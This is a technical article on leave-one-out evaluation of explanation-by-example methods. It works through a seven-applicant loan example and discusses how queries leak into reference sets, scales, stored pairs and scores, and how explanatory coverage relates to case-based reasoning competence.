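# Leave-one-out evaluation of explanation methods, and what goes wrong when every training instance is a query

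## Explaining a decision by example, and what it means to leave one out

Explanation by example is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people they affect. These methods give the person another case, real or invented, to compare with the decision in question, rather than describing the inside of the model. Researchers usually test such methods over a whole dataset by taking each instance in turn as the case to explain, applying the method to the remaining instances, and averaging the scores. This procedure is called leave-one-out, after a much older way of testing predictors. People trust it partly because of that older test, but it is less clear that the reasons for trusting the older test apply here.

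### One refusal, several explanations

A bank might use a classifier, a model that takes an applicant's features (income, credit score, amount requested) and assigns one of a fixed set of outcomes, here "grant" or "refuse". If a refused applicant asks why, that applicant is the *query*, the instance whose classification needs explaining. The *reference set* is the set of instances from which an explanation may be drawn. In case-based reasoning, the part of AI that solves new problems by reusing old ones, this set is called the case base.

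The simplest way to explain a decision by example is to show the *nearest like neighbour*, the instance of the same class that is closest to the query. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) call this a factual explanation. They give the example of a refused loan applicant who is told that an earlier customer with the same salary asked for the same amount and was also refused. This shows that the bank is consistent, but the applicant learns little about what to do next.

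A *counterfactual explanation* is an instance similar to the query that receives a different outcome. It is naturally phrased with "if only". In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) imagine a customer who asks a bank for 70,000 dollars and is refused. If only the customer had asked for 68,000, the bank would have approved the request. When the explanation is a real instance, it is usually the *nearest unlike neighbour*, the instance of another class closest to the query.

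A *semi-factual explanation* is an instance that differs markedly from the query yet receives the same outcome. It is phrased with "even if", as in "Even if the customer had asked for only 10,000 dollars, the bank would still have refused." (This reply and the earlier one could not sensibly apply to the same customer, since a person who succeeds at 68,000 should not fail at 10,000.) The "even if" reply suggests that the size of the loan did not cause the refusal, and that the credit record might have. In experiments by McCloy and Byrne, summarised in *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023), counterfactuals led people to see the altered factor as more of a cause of the outcome, while semi-factuals led them to see it as less of one.

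The last kind, the *precedent*, comes from law and is a past decision that serves as a reason for deciding the present case the same way. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) gives the underlying rule that similar cases deserve similar treatment, so a past decision binds unless the new case differs significantly. Some precedents support a decision *a fortiori*, "all the more so". The 2023 survey by Aryal and Keane traces this idea in XAI to work by Doyle and colleagues in 2004, with a hospital example. A doctor wants to justify discharging a patient with a moderate temperature. Another discharged patient with the same temperature is some support, but a discharged patient with a much higher temperature is better. The bank's equivalent is a loan it granted to somebody with a worse record. Such a precedent is also a semi-factual, and which role it plays depends on the argument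 it is used to support.

### Found cases and made ones

Methods also differ in whether they return an existing instance (*retrieval methods*) or construct a synthetic one (*generating methods*).

The usual recipe for generating a counterfactual comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, and Keane and Smyth set it out as a search for the instance $x'$ that makes this quantity small:

$$L = \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

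Here $f(x')$ is the model's output for the candidate, $y'$ is the outcome the applicant wanted, and $d(x,x')$ is the distance from the query $x$ to the candidate. The first term pushes the candidate across the decision boundary, the second pulls it back towards the query, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the first term. The distance is the sum of the feature differences, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data.

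Nothing in the formula requires that such a person could exist. Keane and Smyth mention advice to earn a million dollars or to change gender. Retrieval avoids such advice because it returns a real person who had those features and got that outcome. Keane and Smyth argue for grounding counterfactuals in known cases for this reason.

Retrieval has the opposite problem, because it can only return instances that are in the reference set. Keane and Smyth illustrate this with an app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. A man weighing 80 kg has drunk six units in one hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. A good counterfactual is someone who differs from him only in that they took an hour and a half to drink the same amount, and who is under the limit. A bad one is a woman of the same weight who drank 6.5 units over three hours on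 a full stomach. She is also under the limit, but she differs from the man in four ways, and he cannot tell which mattered. Retrieval will still return her if she is his nearest unlike neighbour in the reference set.

### Seven applicants

This example uses only seven loan applicants, so readers can check everything by hand. Each applicant has a single creditworthiness score, where higher is better. The bank refused the applicants who scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, and granted loans to those who scored 6, 7 and 9.

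| Applicant | Decision | Nearest unlike neighbour | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | refuse | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | refuse | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | refuse | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | grant | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | grant | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | grant | 4 | 5 |

If the applicant at 1 is the query, the nearest like neighbour is 2, the counterfactual is 6 ("if only you had been at 6"), and the semi-factual is 4 ("even if you had been at 4"). For the applicant at 7, the loan granted at 6 is an a fortiori precedent, because if 6 was good enough, 7 certainly is.

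The distances in the last column add up to 24, so the mean distance from an applicant to the nearest unlike neighbour is 24/7, or 3.43. A leave-one-out evaluation of an explanation method produces this sort of number. Comparing it with the number from the older procedure helps show what is odd about it.

### What a held-out label is good for

A classifier tends to look better on its own training data than it really is. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) attributes this to using the same data to build and test the classifier, and credits Lachenbruch and Mickey, in 1968, with the leave-one-out remedy. This procedure removes one instance, rebuilds the classifier from the rest by the same method, and checks its prediction for the removed instance, then does the same for every other instance.

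*K-fold cross-validation* is the cheaper relative. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes the standard form, in which the analyst splits the data into *k* separate parts (3, 5 and 10 are common), tests on each part a model that has learned only from the others, and averages the scores. Leave-one-out is the special case where *k* equals the number of instances *n*, and it costs *n* rounds of training. Adapted from the notation of Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, the leave-one-out estimate is

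$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\hat f^{(-i)}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\hat f^{(-i)}$ is the model trained without instance $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome on record for that instance, and the loss $\ell$ is zero when prediction and record agree.

Leave-one-out evaluation of a classifier depends on knowing the correct label $y_i$ for each held-out instance. Suppose the bank's classifier copies the decision of the nearest applicant on file. It cannot make an error on its own training data, because every applicant is their own nearest neighbour. If we hold out the applicant at 4, the nearest one left is at 3, so the classifier predicts a refusal, which matches the bank's records. The other six predictions are also correct, so the leave-one-out error is 0 out of 7. Seven applicants may be too few to prove much, but we can check each prediction against a recorded decision.

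Even when the correct answers are known, cross-validation may not measure the error of the model in hand. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary least-squares regression, it instead estimates the average error of models that the same method would produce from other training sets of the same kind. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, add that leave-one-out usually has little bias from training on less data, since each model trains on all but one instance, but that its result can vary considerably between datasets.

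They also insist on specifying what counts as "one". Six hundred segments of brain recording from 30 people are still only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. A bank has the same problem when one customer applies twice, because holding out one application leaves the other in the data. That other application can help an explanation method. If it was a slightly smaller request that succeeded, it would make an excellent counterfactual, but a new customer would have no such application in the data.

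### No answer key for explanations

An explanation has no $y_i$ to compare it with. The bank's file records the decision each applicant received but not which explanation the applicant should have received, and no ordinary dataset records that. The evaluator can check only the class. A counterfactual must get the other outcome, and a semi-factual must get the same one. The data don't show which of the instances that pass this check is best.

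So researchers score something else and hope that it tracks quality. Keane and Smyth acknowledge that a proper test would need a series of user trials, which were beyond the scope of their study. They instead used distance as "a proxy for the utility of the explanation", reasoning that closer counterfactuals are more likely to be useful. That is a reasonable guess, but a low score shows only that the counterfactuals were close.

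How far an explanation should be from the query depends on the kind of explanation. A counterfactual should be near the query. For semi-factuals, Aryal and Keane count a larger distance as better in their 2023 benchmark, because "even if you had doubled your income" is more convincing than "even if you had earned ten dollars more".

Another common proxy is sparsity, the number of features that differ between query and explanation. Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual good if it changes at most two features. They cite experiments on how people learn categories as support, but note that XAI researchers had not specifically tested the preference for sparse explanations. Such a limit lets researchers report *explanatory coverage*, the share of queries for which the method finds an acceptable explanation. Coverage depends on what limit they choose, even though it sounds more like a success rate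 than distance does.

Methods that generate explanatory instances also need a check on how plausible those instances are. One such check is the *plausibility score*, the distance from an explanation to the nearest known instance, where lower is better. A retrieved instance always scores zero because it is a known instance.

The seven applicants show how these proxies can conflict. No retrieval method can achieve a mean distance below 3.43, because the nearest unlike neighbour is by definition the closest real instance on the other side. A method that generates counterfactuals can go lower. If the classifier's boundary is at 5, midway between the last refusal and the first grant, the method can place each counterfactual just across it, which shortens every distance by almost exactly 1. The total falls from 24 to about 17, and the mean to about 2.43.

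These explanations are clearly better on distance. But nobody has ever applied at 5, so the plausibility score rises from 0 to about 1, and the advice to the applicant at 4 ("just over 5 will do") relies on trusting the classifier in a gap where the bank has no experience. We could test a predictor by looking up what happened to an applicant at 5.1. No such applicant exists here, and even if one did, the record would show only whether the bank granted the loan, not whether telling somebody 5.1 was more helpful than telling them 6.

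### Three practices with one name

Researchers use "leave-one-out" for at least three different operations, and readers can easily mistake a result from one for a result from another.

In the evaluation described so far, the evaluator holds out the query by removing an applicant from the reference set, then asks the method to explain that applicant's decision from the others. This removal is essential for a nearest like neighbour, since otherwise every applicant would retrieve themselves at distance zero. Whether to retrain the classifier without the query is a separate choice. In *fixed-model leave-one-out*, the model stays as trained, with the query among its training data, which makes the query a *seen query*. In *refitted leave-one-out*, the evaluator also retrains the model without the query. Readers cannot tell from the name "leave-one-out" alone which version was used. Aryal and Keane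 describe both computational experiments in their 2026 paper as leave-one-out cross-validation, a term from the evaluation of predictors, although they score explanations.

*Leave-one-out retraining* means training a model again without one example to measure that example's effect on a prediction. It is a method of data attribution, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines as estimating how a model's output would change if somebody removed or reweighted a training example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) treats this retraining as the straightforward way to get a ground truth for such estimates. The computation can look identical to refitted leave-one-out evaluation, since both remove one instance and train a new model. But data attribution removes an applicant as a suspected cause of a prediction that may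 concern somebody else, whereas the applicant removed in a refitted evaluation is the person who wants an explanation.

Then there is the removal of an input feature, where every applicant stays and part of the description goes. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, define the score of feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

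which is the model's output on the full input minus its output without that feature. Their toy case multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. Setting any one of them to zero makes the product zero, so each input scores 24. The model itself does not change. A variant does retrain: *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed leave-one-covariate-out, which fits the model again without one feature and measures how much the prediction error grows, and *xplainfi* (2026), a package for the programming language R, implements it.

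The discussion below covers holding out the query and leave-one-out retraining, because each removes an instance from a set that the explanation, the model or the score depends on. It does not cover feature removal.

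## How a leave-one-out evaluation runs, step by step

In *Case-Based Reasoning 6*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Auckland, Watson describes the procedure as removing each case from 1 to *n* in turn and using it as the query. Removal is the difficult step because a dataset usually determines several things besides the list that an explanation method searches, such as the scale for measuring distances, and deleting a row from the list doesn't change them.

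With the rebuilding made explicit, the loop looks like this:

```
given: dataset D of n instances; procedures prepare, train, explain, score

model = train(D)                              (fixed-model version only)

for i = 1 to n
    query = D[i]                              choose
    R     = D without row i                   remove
    aux   = prepare(R)                        rebuild
    model = train(R)                          (refitted version only)
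    e     = explain(query, model, R, aux)     explain
    s[i]  = score(query, e, model, R, aux)    score
    D     = R with row i put back             restore

report the mean of s and the share of queries explained     aggregate
```

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | dataset, row number | the query and its outcome |
| Remove | dataset, row number | a reference set of *n* − 1 instances |
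| Rebuild | reference set | feature ranges, stored pairs, density models; a new model if refitting |
| Explain | query, model, reference set, rebuilt quantities | an explanation, or none |
| Score | the same, plus the explanation | a number, or a recorded failure |
| Restore | reference set, query | the original dataset |
| Aggregate | *n* scores | a mean and a success rate |

For the applicant at 2 in the loan example, removal leaves a reference set of 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9. A method that retrieves counterfactuals returns 6, at a distance of 4. The applicant at 2 then goes back into the set before the applicant at 3 comes out. If a program skips this step, the reference set shrinks with each query. By the time the program reached the applicant at 6, all four refused applicants would be gone, so there would be no counterfactual to retrieve.

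Before averaging the results, the evaluator has to decide how to handle failures. If the bank accepts a counterfactual only within a distance of 3, four of the seven applicants have one, and the mean distance for those four is 2.5, compared with 3.43 for all seven. The method is the same in both cases, so a mean over successes is hard to interpret without the success rate.

### The query in its own reference set

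If the evaluator skips the removal, every applicant's nearest like neighbour is that same applicant, and the mean distance is 0, which looks perfect. With the removal, the mean distance is 8/7, or about 1.14.

Whether this happens can depend on whether the programmer passes query points to the search function. The user guide of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python, gives an example that stores six points and then passes the same six points as queries. Each point comes back as its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. If the programmer passes no query points, the search returns the neighbours of every stored point and does not count any point as its own neighbour, according to the scikit-learn reference page.

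Watson recommends the version without removal as a separate test, called "leave one in", in which the query should exactly match itself. This is a sensible first check on the retrieval code. If an applicant does not match itself at distance 0, something is probably wrong with the distance function.

This error doesn't affect counterfactual retrieval, because the query has the wrong class to be its own counterfactual. The mean is 3.43 with or without the query, so the error is easy to miss when code written for counterfactuals is reused for semi-factuals. One older method, which Aryal and Keane trace to Cummins and Bridge, finds the query's nearest unlike neighbour and then picks the instance of the query's own class that is closest to that neighbour. For the applicant at 4, the nearest unlike neighbour is 6, and the refused applicant closest to 6 is the one at 4, so the method returns the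 query as its own semi-factual. With the query removed, it returns 3 instead. That is also a poor semi-factual, since a lower score obviously wouldn't have helped, but it accurately reflects what is available in the rest of the data.

### Ranges, spreads and densities

Most distance functions rescale the features first, so that income in dollars does not swamp age in years. The scale usually comes from the data. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, describe a package for the programming language R whose default is the Gower distance:

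$$d_G(x,q)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\delta_j,\qquad \delta_j=\frac{|x_j-q_j|}{R_j}\ \text{ for a numerical feature } j$$

Here $p$ is the number of features and $R_j$ is the range of feature $j$, its largest observed value minus its smallest. For a categorical feature, $\delta_j$ is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they differ.

The seven applicants' values run from 1 to 9, a range of 8. The applicant at 9 has a counterfactual at 4, so the Gower distance between them is 5/8, or 0.63. Removing the applicant at 9 shrinks the range to 6, and the distance becomes 5/6, or 0.83. Removing the applicant at 1 instead raises that applicant's distance from 0.63 to 0.71. The other five distances stay the same, because removing any of those applicants leaves the range at 8. The mean distance over all seven rises from 0.43 to 0.47.

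The second number is not obviously better. It is closer to what a new applicant would get, because the bank would have fixed its scale before that person applied. But it is also an average of distances measured on three different scales, and a Gower distance can now exceed its intended maximum of 1. The cleanest solution is probably to take the range from outside the data, for instance from the lowest and highest scores the bank's system can issue, so that no query can affect it.

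Other measures of spread depend less on any single instance than the range does. In their 2023 benchmark, Aryal and Keane have one method treat two feature values as the same if they differ by less than 20% of the feature's standard deviation. Removing the applicant at 9 lowers that threshold from 0.58 to 0.46, but in a dataset of thousands, removing one row rarely changes a standard deviation noticeably. It can still change the range a lot, because the range depends on only two instances however large the dataset is. The distance in the formula that Keane and Smyth take from Wachter and colleagues divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. For the loan applicants, this is 2 with or without the applicant at 9.

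Models of what counts as normal data raise the same problem. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists density estimates and outlier detectors among the ways to judge whether a counterfactual is plausible, some of them fitted to the full dataset. A kernel density estimate places a bell curve on every instance and averages the curves. Suppose a method constructs a synthetic explanation at 2.4 for the query, the applicant at 2. With bell curves of standard deviation 1 on all seven applicants, the density at 2.4 is 0.138. Without the query's own curve it is 0.099, so including the query makes its explanation look about 40% more typical.

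The evaluator can remove an applicant from a density estimate by subtracting one curve. An autoencoder is harder to correct. It is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct instances, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an instance is unusual. Dandl and colleagues list this error as one measure of plausibility. The evaluator cannot subtract one applicant from the weights of a trained network, so a clean leave-one-out run would need to train the autoencoder *n* times.

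### Stored explanation pairs

The most direct leak of this kind occurs in methods that store old explanations for reuse. Keane and Smyth's technique generates a counterfactual by copying the pattern of an existing one. It first collects every pair of instances that belong to different classes and differ in at most two features. It stores each pair twice, once with each member as the query.

The technique finds the stored pair whose query is most similar to the new query. It keeps the new query's values for the features on which the pair agrees, and copies the remaining one or two values from the pair's counterfactual. The model then classifies the result. If the class has not changed, the technique tries the values of other instances from the counterfactual's class, starting with those nearest to the new query, until the class changes or the candidates run out.

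In the blood-alcohol example, the 80 kg drinker's good counterfactual spread the same drinks over an hour and a half instead of one hour. If the evaluator builds the store from the full dataset and only then removes the drinker, the most similar stored query is the drinker himself, at distance 0. The technique keeps his weight, gender, meal and units, and copies the hour and a half from his stored counterfactual. The result looks like a successful generation, but it duplicates a counterfactual that was already in the data.

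In a clean run, the technique would have to use someone else's case. Suppose the nearest remaining pair has an 85 kg man who was over the limit after an hour, and a similar man who took two hours and was under. The candidate for the drinker is then an 80 kg man who took two hours, and the model may or may not put him under the limit. The technique is meant for this situation, which the leaked run never tests for this drinker.

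The pairs are in a separate table, so fixing this requires deleting both entries that contain the drinker, as well as deleting him from the case base. Keane and Smyth avoid the problem in their experiment by selecting 10% of the cases at random as queries and building the store from the rest.

The leak's effect on coverage is also limited, because it changes the result only for queries that already have a good counterfactual in the data. Other queries appear in no stored pair. In Keane and Smyth's five test datasets, about 11% of cases on average had a good counterfactual, so a leak could have added at most about 11 percentage points to coverage.

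### The model and the score

The model may also have been trained on the query. This is by design in fixed-model leave-one-out, and how much it matters depends on how closely the model fits its training data.

The score is easier to overlook because it comes after the explanation and often runs in separate code. To compute the plausibility score, the evaluator has to decide which instances count as known. If the query counts, the synthetic explanation at 2.4 scores 0.4, its distance from the query, which is the nearest applicant. If the query does not count, the nearest is the applicant at 3, and the score is 0.6. A synthetic counterfactual usually starts from the query and moves as little as possible, so it tends to end up nearby. Counting the query as known therefore rewards a method for staying near its starting point, which the distance score already does.

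This gives a simple test for published results. Suppose the plausibility score is the distance from the explanation to the single nearest known instance. If the query is among the known instances, the score can't be larger than the distance from the explanation to the query, measured with the same distance function. One explanation with a larger score therefore shows that the evaluator left the query out. A smaller score doesn't show that the query was included, because another known instance may be closer to the explanation.

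Scores based on counting neighbours can shift too. One of Aryal and Keane's measures for semi-factuals is the percentage of the dataset that lies nearer to the query than the semi-factual does, where higher is better. For the applicant at 1 and a semi-factual at 4, two of the six remaining applicants, or 33%, lie nearer. If the query counts as its own neighbour, the figure is three out of seven, or 43%.

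### Duplicates

Removing the query's row does not help if the dataset contains a duplicate of it. Suppose an eighth applicant also scores 2 and is also refused. When the first applicant at 2 is the query, the nearest like neighbour is the eighth applicant, at distance 0, and the plausibility score of the explanation at 2.4 goes back to 0.4.

Whether this is an error depends on who the eighth applicant is. Two people can easily have the same score, and a future applicant may well match someone on file, in which case distance 0 is correct. If the eighth applicant is the same person applying again, or a copy created when two files were merged, the query is still in the reference set, and the evaluator should remove every row that belongs to that person. If the data has no customer numbers, the evaluator can't tell these cases apart. It then seems reasonable to run the evaluation twice, once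 removing only the query's row and once removing every identical row as well, and to report both results.

Duplicates also break a common shortcut, which is to leave the query in the training set, ask for the two nearest neighbours and discard the first, assuming it is the query. If the query has a duplicate, both are at distance 0, and the search may list the duplicate first. The program then discards the duplicate and keeps the query. Removing the query by row number avoids this.

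A duplicate can also have the opposite outcome. If the bank had granted a loan to the eighth applicant, the counterfactual for the applicant at 2 would lie at distance 0. This is the best possible distance score, but the explanation would be useless because it would contain no changes. It would still show that the bank's decisions are inconsistent, or that they depend on something missing from the data.

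### What published software does with the query

Dandl and colleagues train the model without the query in all three of their article's worked examples, but they do not always leave the query out of the reference data. In the first example, which uses the German Credit dataset of 1,000 bank customers, they leave row 998 out of the training data to imitate a new customer, and note in a footnote that the package can also explain training points. In another, they leave out row 100 when training a model to predict the concentration of retinol in blood plasma, but then give the package the full table. In an example with the Iris flower dataset, they omit row 150 from both the training data and the reference data.

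The code for the German Credit example does not name the table that the package should use as reference data, but the printed scores show that the table did not include the query, row 998. The first counterfactual lowers the requested amount by 5,220 and changes nothing else. It lies 0.0410 from the query and 0.0422 from the nearest known customer. If the query were among the known customers, the second distance could not be larger than the first. The next two counterfactuals lower the amount further, and for each of them the two distances still add up to 0.0832, because they are moving away from the query and towards one particular customer.

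In the plasma example, the leftover row does not harm retrieval. The search looks for a predicted concentration above 500, and the model predicts 343 for row 100, so the query cannot be returned as its own explanation. The row can still affect the scores, because the package's source code, *Counterfactuals Class*, in a build from March 2023, computes the plausibility score against every row of the table it holds, without skipping the query. The manual page, R Documentation's *Counterfactuals Class*, describes this score as the distance to the nearest training points, which is slightly wrong here because row 100 is in the table but was never in the training data.

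The safe way to do a leave-one-out run with this package is to build a new reference table for each query, with that query left out. Building the table once and looping over its rows gives plausibility scores computed with the query among the known instances.

### Leave-one-out, k-fold or a separate test set

Leave-one-out is one of three common designs. In *k*-fold evaluation, the evaluator holds out a group of queries and explains them using the remaining groups. With a separate test set, the evaluator sets aside *m* queries at the start and never uses them for anything else. The table gives the general formula for each design and, in brackets, the figure for 1,000 instances, ten folds and a test set of 200.

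| | Leave-one-out | *k*-fold | Separate test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of reference set | *n* − 1 (999) | *n* − *n*/*k* (900) | *n* − *m* (800) |
| Times the model is trained | 1 if fixed, *n* if refitted (1,000) | *k* (10) | 1 |
| Distance computations | *n*(*n* − 1) (999,000) | *n*²(1 − 1/*k*) (900,000) | *m*(*n* − *m*) (160,000) |
| Question answered | How well can the rest of this dataset explain each of its members? | How well does the method explain new cases from a somewhat smaller dataset? | How well do this one model and reference set explain new cases? |

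The loop compares each of the *n* queries with the *n* − 1 remaining instances, so it computes *n*² − *n* distances, or roughly *n*² when *n* is large. For the seven applicants, that is 42. Distance is symmetric, so a program can compute the distance for each pair once and store it, which reduces the total to 21, as long as the scale stays the same for every query. A search for counterfactuals can also skip pairs from the same class, which leaves 4 × 3 = 12.

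Ten-fold evaluation trains 10 models instead of 1,000, but it saves only a tenth of the distance computations. It also prevents queries in the same fold from serving as counterfactuals for each other. If the applicants at 4 and 6 fall into the same fold, the nearest available counterfactual is at 7 for the applicant at 4 and at 3 for the applicant at 6, and both distances rise from 2 to 3. For a method that retrieves nearest unlike neighbours, *k*-fold distances can never be smaller than leave-one-out distances on the same data and scale. An evaluator should not compare a leave-one-out result for one method with a ten-fold result for another.

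The quadratic growth makes large datasets slow to evaluate. Aryal and Keane ran leave-one-out for five methods on seven datasets with 107,462 instances in total, and report that this took about 40 hours on a machine with 40 cores. One full pass over their largest dataset, which has 39,239 loans, needs about 1.5 billion distance computations. The three largest datasets account for about 98% of the distance computations across all seven. One of the methods also fits a small local model for every query, which adds to the run time.

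Generating methods can need far more computation. One method in Dandl and colleagues' package is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of 20 candidates by default. In their benchmark it could run for up to 500 generations, which allows about 10,000 candidates per query. Plausibility is also one of its objectives, so each candidate must be compared with the known instances. With 1,000 known instances, that could mean about ten million distance computations for one query, while simple retrieval needs 999.

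This is presumably why they did not run leave-one-out. They took ten random queries from each of six datasets, held them out of training, and explained them for five kinds of model. Generating the counterfactuals still took 37 hours spread over 14 processors. Treating every row as a query would have meant 100,718 queries for each kind of model instead of 60, which would have taken years at a similar rate.

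To reduce computation while keeping the reference set at full size, the evaluator can draw a random sample of *m* rows and run the loop only for those, removing and restoring each one in turn. This requires *m*(*n* − 1) distance computations, and at most *m* rounds of training if the evaluator refits the model. The average over these rows estimates the full leave-one-out average, with some extra sampling error.

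## Measuring how much of a dataset can be explained from the rest

A bank that can find a good counterfactual for 30% of the applicants on file might expect to find one for about 30% of next year's applicants. Explanatory coverage is interesting mostly because it lets us make this forecast, which is sound only if next year's applicants resemble the ones on file. Researchers in case-based reasoning relied on the same assumption in the 1990s to estimate how many problems a system could solve.

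### Stored cases as stand-ins for future problems

Case-based systems slow down as they collect cases, because they have more to search. Deleting cases makes them faster, but it can also leave them unable to solve certain problems. Smyth and Keane, in *Remembering To Forget*, a paper from 1995, looked for cases that a system could delete safely. They defined the coverage of a case as the set of target problems that it can solve. Nobody can list all the problems that might arrive, so they treated the case base as a sample of those problems and counted stored cases instead. Watson's slides from the University of Auckland set out the ideal and the practical version, where $T$ is the set of target problems and $C$ is the case base:

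$$\text{ideal: } \{t\in T : c \text{ solves } t\}\qquad \text{practical: } \{c'\in C : c \text{ solves } c'\}$$

In the practical version, each stored case becomes a test problem for the others. Smyth and Keane call a case *pivotal* if no other case can solve it, meaning that it fails a leave-one-out test. Their deletion policy removes pivotal cases last. They tested it on a system that values houses. The system started with 50 cases, could solve all 160 test problems, and could hold at most 75 cases as it learned. With their policy, it could still solve all the problems at the end. Random deletion reduced its ability to 86% of the original level, and a policy that considered only speed reduced it to 80%. Smyth and Keane warn that their policies will work less well if the stored cases represent future problems poorly.

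Smyth and McKenna later made the assumption explicit: "The case base is a representative sample of the target problem space" (quoted in Leake and Wilson, 2011, *How Many Cases Do You Need?*). They reasoned that if past cases did not resemble future problems, case-based reasoning would be the wrong tool for the task anyway.

This is reasonable to say of a system that already works. It is less helpful for judging whether a particular set of cases is representative, because it gives a condition for success but no evidence that the condition holds. A bank that has lent only in one city may be right to use case-based reasoning and still have unrepresentative cases. Marquer, Badra and colleagues, in *Less is Better*, expect the assumption to hold in suitable domains once a case base is mature, but add that it can fail if the problems change over time. They instead measure competence against a separate,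 specified set of cases.

### Leake and Wilson's objection

Leake and Wilson accept the assumption for its original purpose, choosing what to delete from a case base that already covers its problems well. They object to applying it to systems that are still collecting cases, because the first few dozen cases may not be representative. A developer who wants to predict how much the next cases will add may therefore need a different method.

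One proposed method uses Monte Carlo (random) sampling to estimate coverage. It picks points uniformly from the space of possible problems and counts a point as covered if the nearest stored case is similar enough. The method doesn't require correct answers for these points, and it can use as many points as computing time allows, whereas leave-one-out can't have more queries than there are stored cases.

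The experiments used four classification datasets, about web advertisements, physics particles, incomes and cars. Leake and Wilson split each dataset into ten random parts, built a growing case base from one part, and measured its true accuracy on the other nine. At each size, they compared this accuracy with four estimates:

- leave-one-out with every stored case as a query
- leave-one-out with no more queries than the Monte Carlo method had sample points
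- the Monte Carlo method with 50 points
- a measure from Smyth and McKenna that divides the cases into groups with overlapping coverage and gives each group $G$ a value of $1+|G|\,(1-\text{density})$, where density is the average similarity between members

On the advertisements and particles datasets, both kinds of leave-one-out and the Monte Carlo method followed the true accuracy closely after an initial lag. On the incomes and cars datasets, full leave-one-out gave the most accurate estimates, followed by limited leave-one-out and then Monte Carlo. The group measure rose in a nearly straight line as the case base grew, even where accuracy had levelled off. For judging a case base's current quality, then, full leave-one-out did at least as well as the method meant to improve on it.

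The Monte Carlo method was more useful for prediction. Leake and Wilson fitted each set of estimates with the curve $f(x)=c\,(1-(x+b)^{-p})$, where $x$ is the number of cases and $c$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. They used the fitted curves to predict how much accuracy further cases would add, and the Monte Carlo predictions were generally better than the leave-one-out ones. They also predicted how many cases the system would need to come within 5% of its final accuracy. The table gives the errors after 120 cases, as a percentage of the final size of the case base.

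| Dataset | Limited leave-one-out | Full leave-one-out | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | no prediction | 19% | 15% |
| Particles | no prediction | 27% | 2% |
| Incomes | 5% | 13% | 10% |
| Cars | 1,038% | 15% | 18% |

The Monte Carlo method beat full leave-one-out on three of the four datasets. Its error on this task was higher over the whole range of sizes, but it could often make a prediction when the leave-one-out curve could not be fitted.

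These experiments did not test the more worrying form of the objection, in which the stored cases are biased. Leake and Wilson drew the stored cases and the test problems at random from the same data, so their case bases were small but not biased. If a bank's first customers all came from one city, its file would be biased, and leave-one-out might do much worse on it. Uniform sampling makes its own assumption, that every possible applicant is equally likely to apply.

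### Explanatory coverage as a formula

Keane and Smyth adapted the idea of competence to explanations by replacing "c solves c′" with "c explains c′". The explanatory coverage of a case base $C$ is

$$\mathrm{XPCoverage}(C)=\frac{\big|\{c'\in C : \text{some } c\in C\setminus\{c'\} \text{ explains } c'\}\big|}{|C|}$$

This definition includes leave-one-out, because $c'$ may not explain itself. It differs from competence, which is defined by whether one case solves another, not whether one explains another. We can check whether a case solves another by looking at the recorded solution, but whether it explains another depends on a rule that the evaluator chooses. For Keane and Smyth, $c$ explains $c'$ if the two belong to different classes and differ on at most two features.

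That rule would accept any counterfactual for the seven loan applicants, since they have only one feature. Suppose instead that a counterfactual is good if it lies within a distance of 2. The refused applicant at 4 and the successful applicant at 6 are then good counterfactuals for each other, and no other applicant has one. Coverage is 2/7, or 29%.

Both successes come from the same pair, so if the bank deletes the applicant at 4, coverage among the remaining six is zero. If it keeps everyone and adds a refused applicant at 5, coverage rises from 2/7 (29%) to 4/8 (50%), because the new applicant is a good counterfactual for those at 6 and 7, and the applicant at 6 is a good counterfactual for the new one. Larger datasets may be less sensitive to a single applicant.

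The share of new applicants with a good counterfactual on file depends on their scores, so it may differ from the original 29%. If the bank's classifier has its boundary at 5, a new applicant has a good counterfactual on file when their score is between 4 and 6. If scores are spread evenly from 1 to 9, as in uniform Monte Carlo sampling, 25% of applicants fall in that range. If the bank starts to attract mostly borderline applicants, the share could rise to nearly 100% without any change to the file.

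### Counting pairs and counting cases

Keane and Smyth's first experiment covered 20 datasets often used in case-based reasoning, ranging from 150 iris flowers to 9,291 blood-alcohol records. They paired cases from different classes and counted the features on which each pair differed. The share of good pairs rounds to 0% in 17 of the datasets. It is 1.5% in the blood-alcohol data and 0.3% in both the Iris and Votes datasets. Most pairs differed on more than five features.

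This scarcity comes partly from exact matching, which treats incomes of 50,000 and 50,001 dollars as different. Keane and Smyth therefore also counted values within 1% of each other as equal. They found more good pairs, but the share typically stayed very low.

Coverage can still be high when the share of good pairs is low, because a query needs only one good counterfactual. The seven applicants form 12 pairs with different outcomes, of which one is good, so 8% of the pairs are good while coverage is 29%. In the blood-alcohol data, 1.5% of 19 million pairs is 285,000 pairs, or an average of about 61 good counterfactuals per record. These could be concentrated around a small number of records, but the percentage of pairs doesn't show whether they are.

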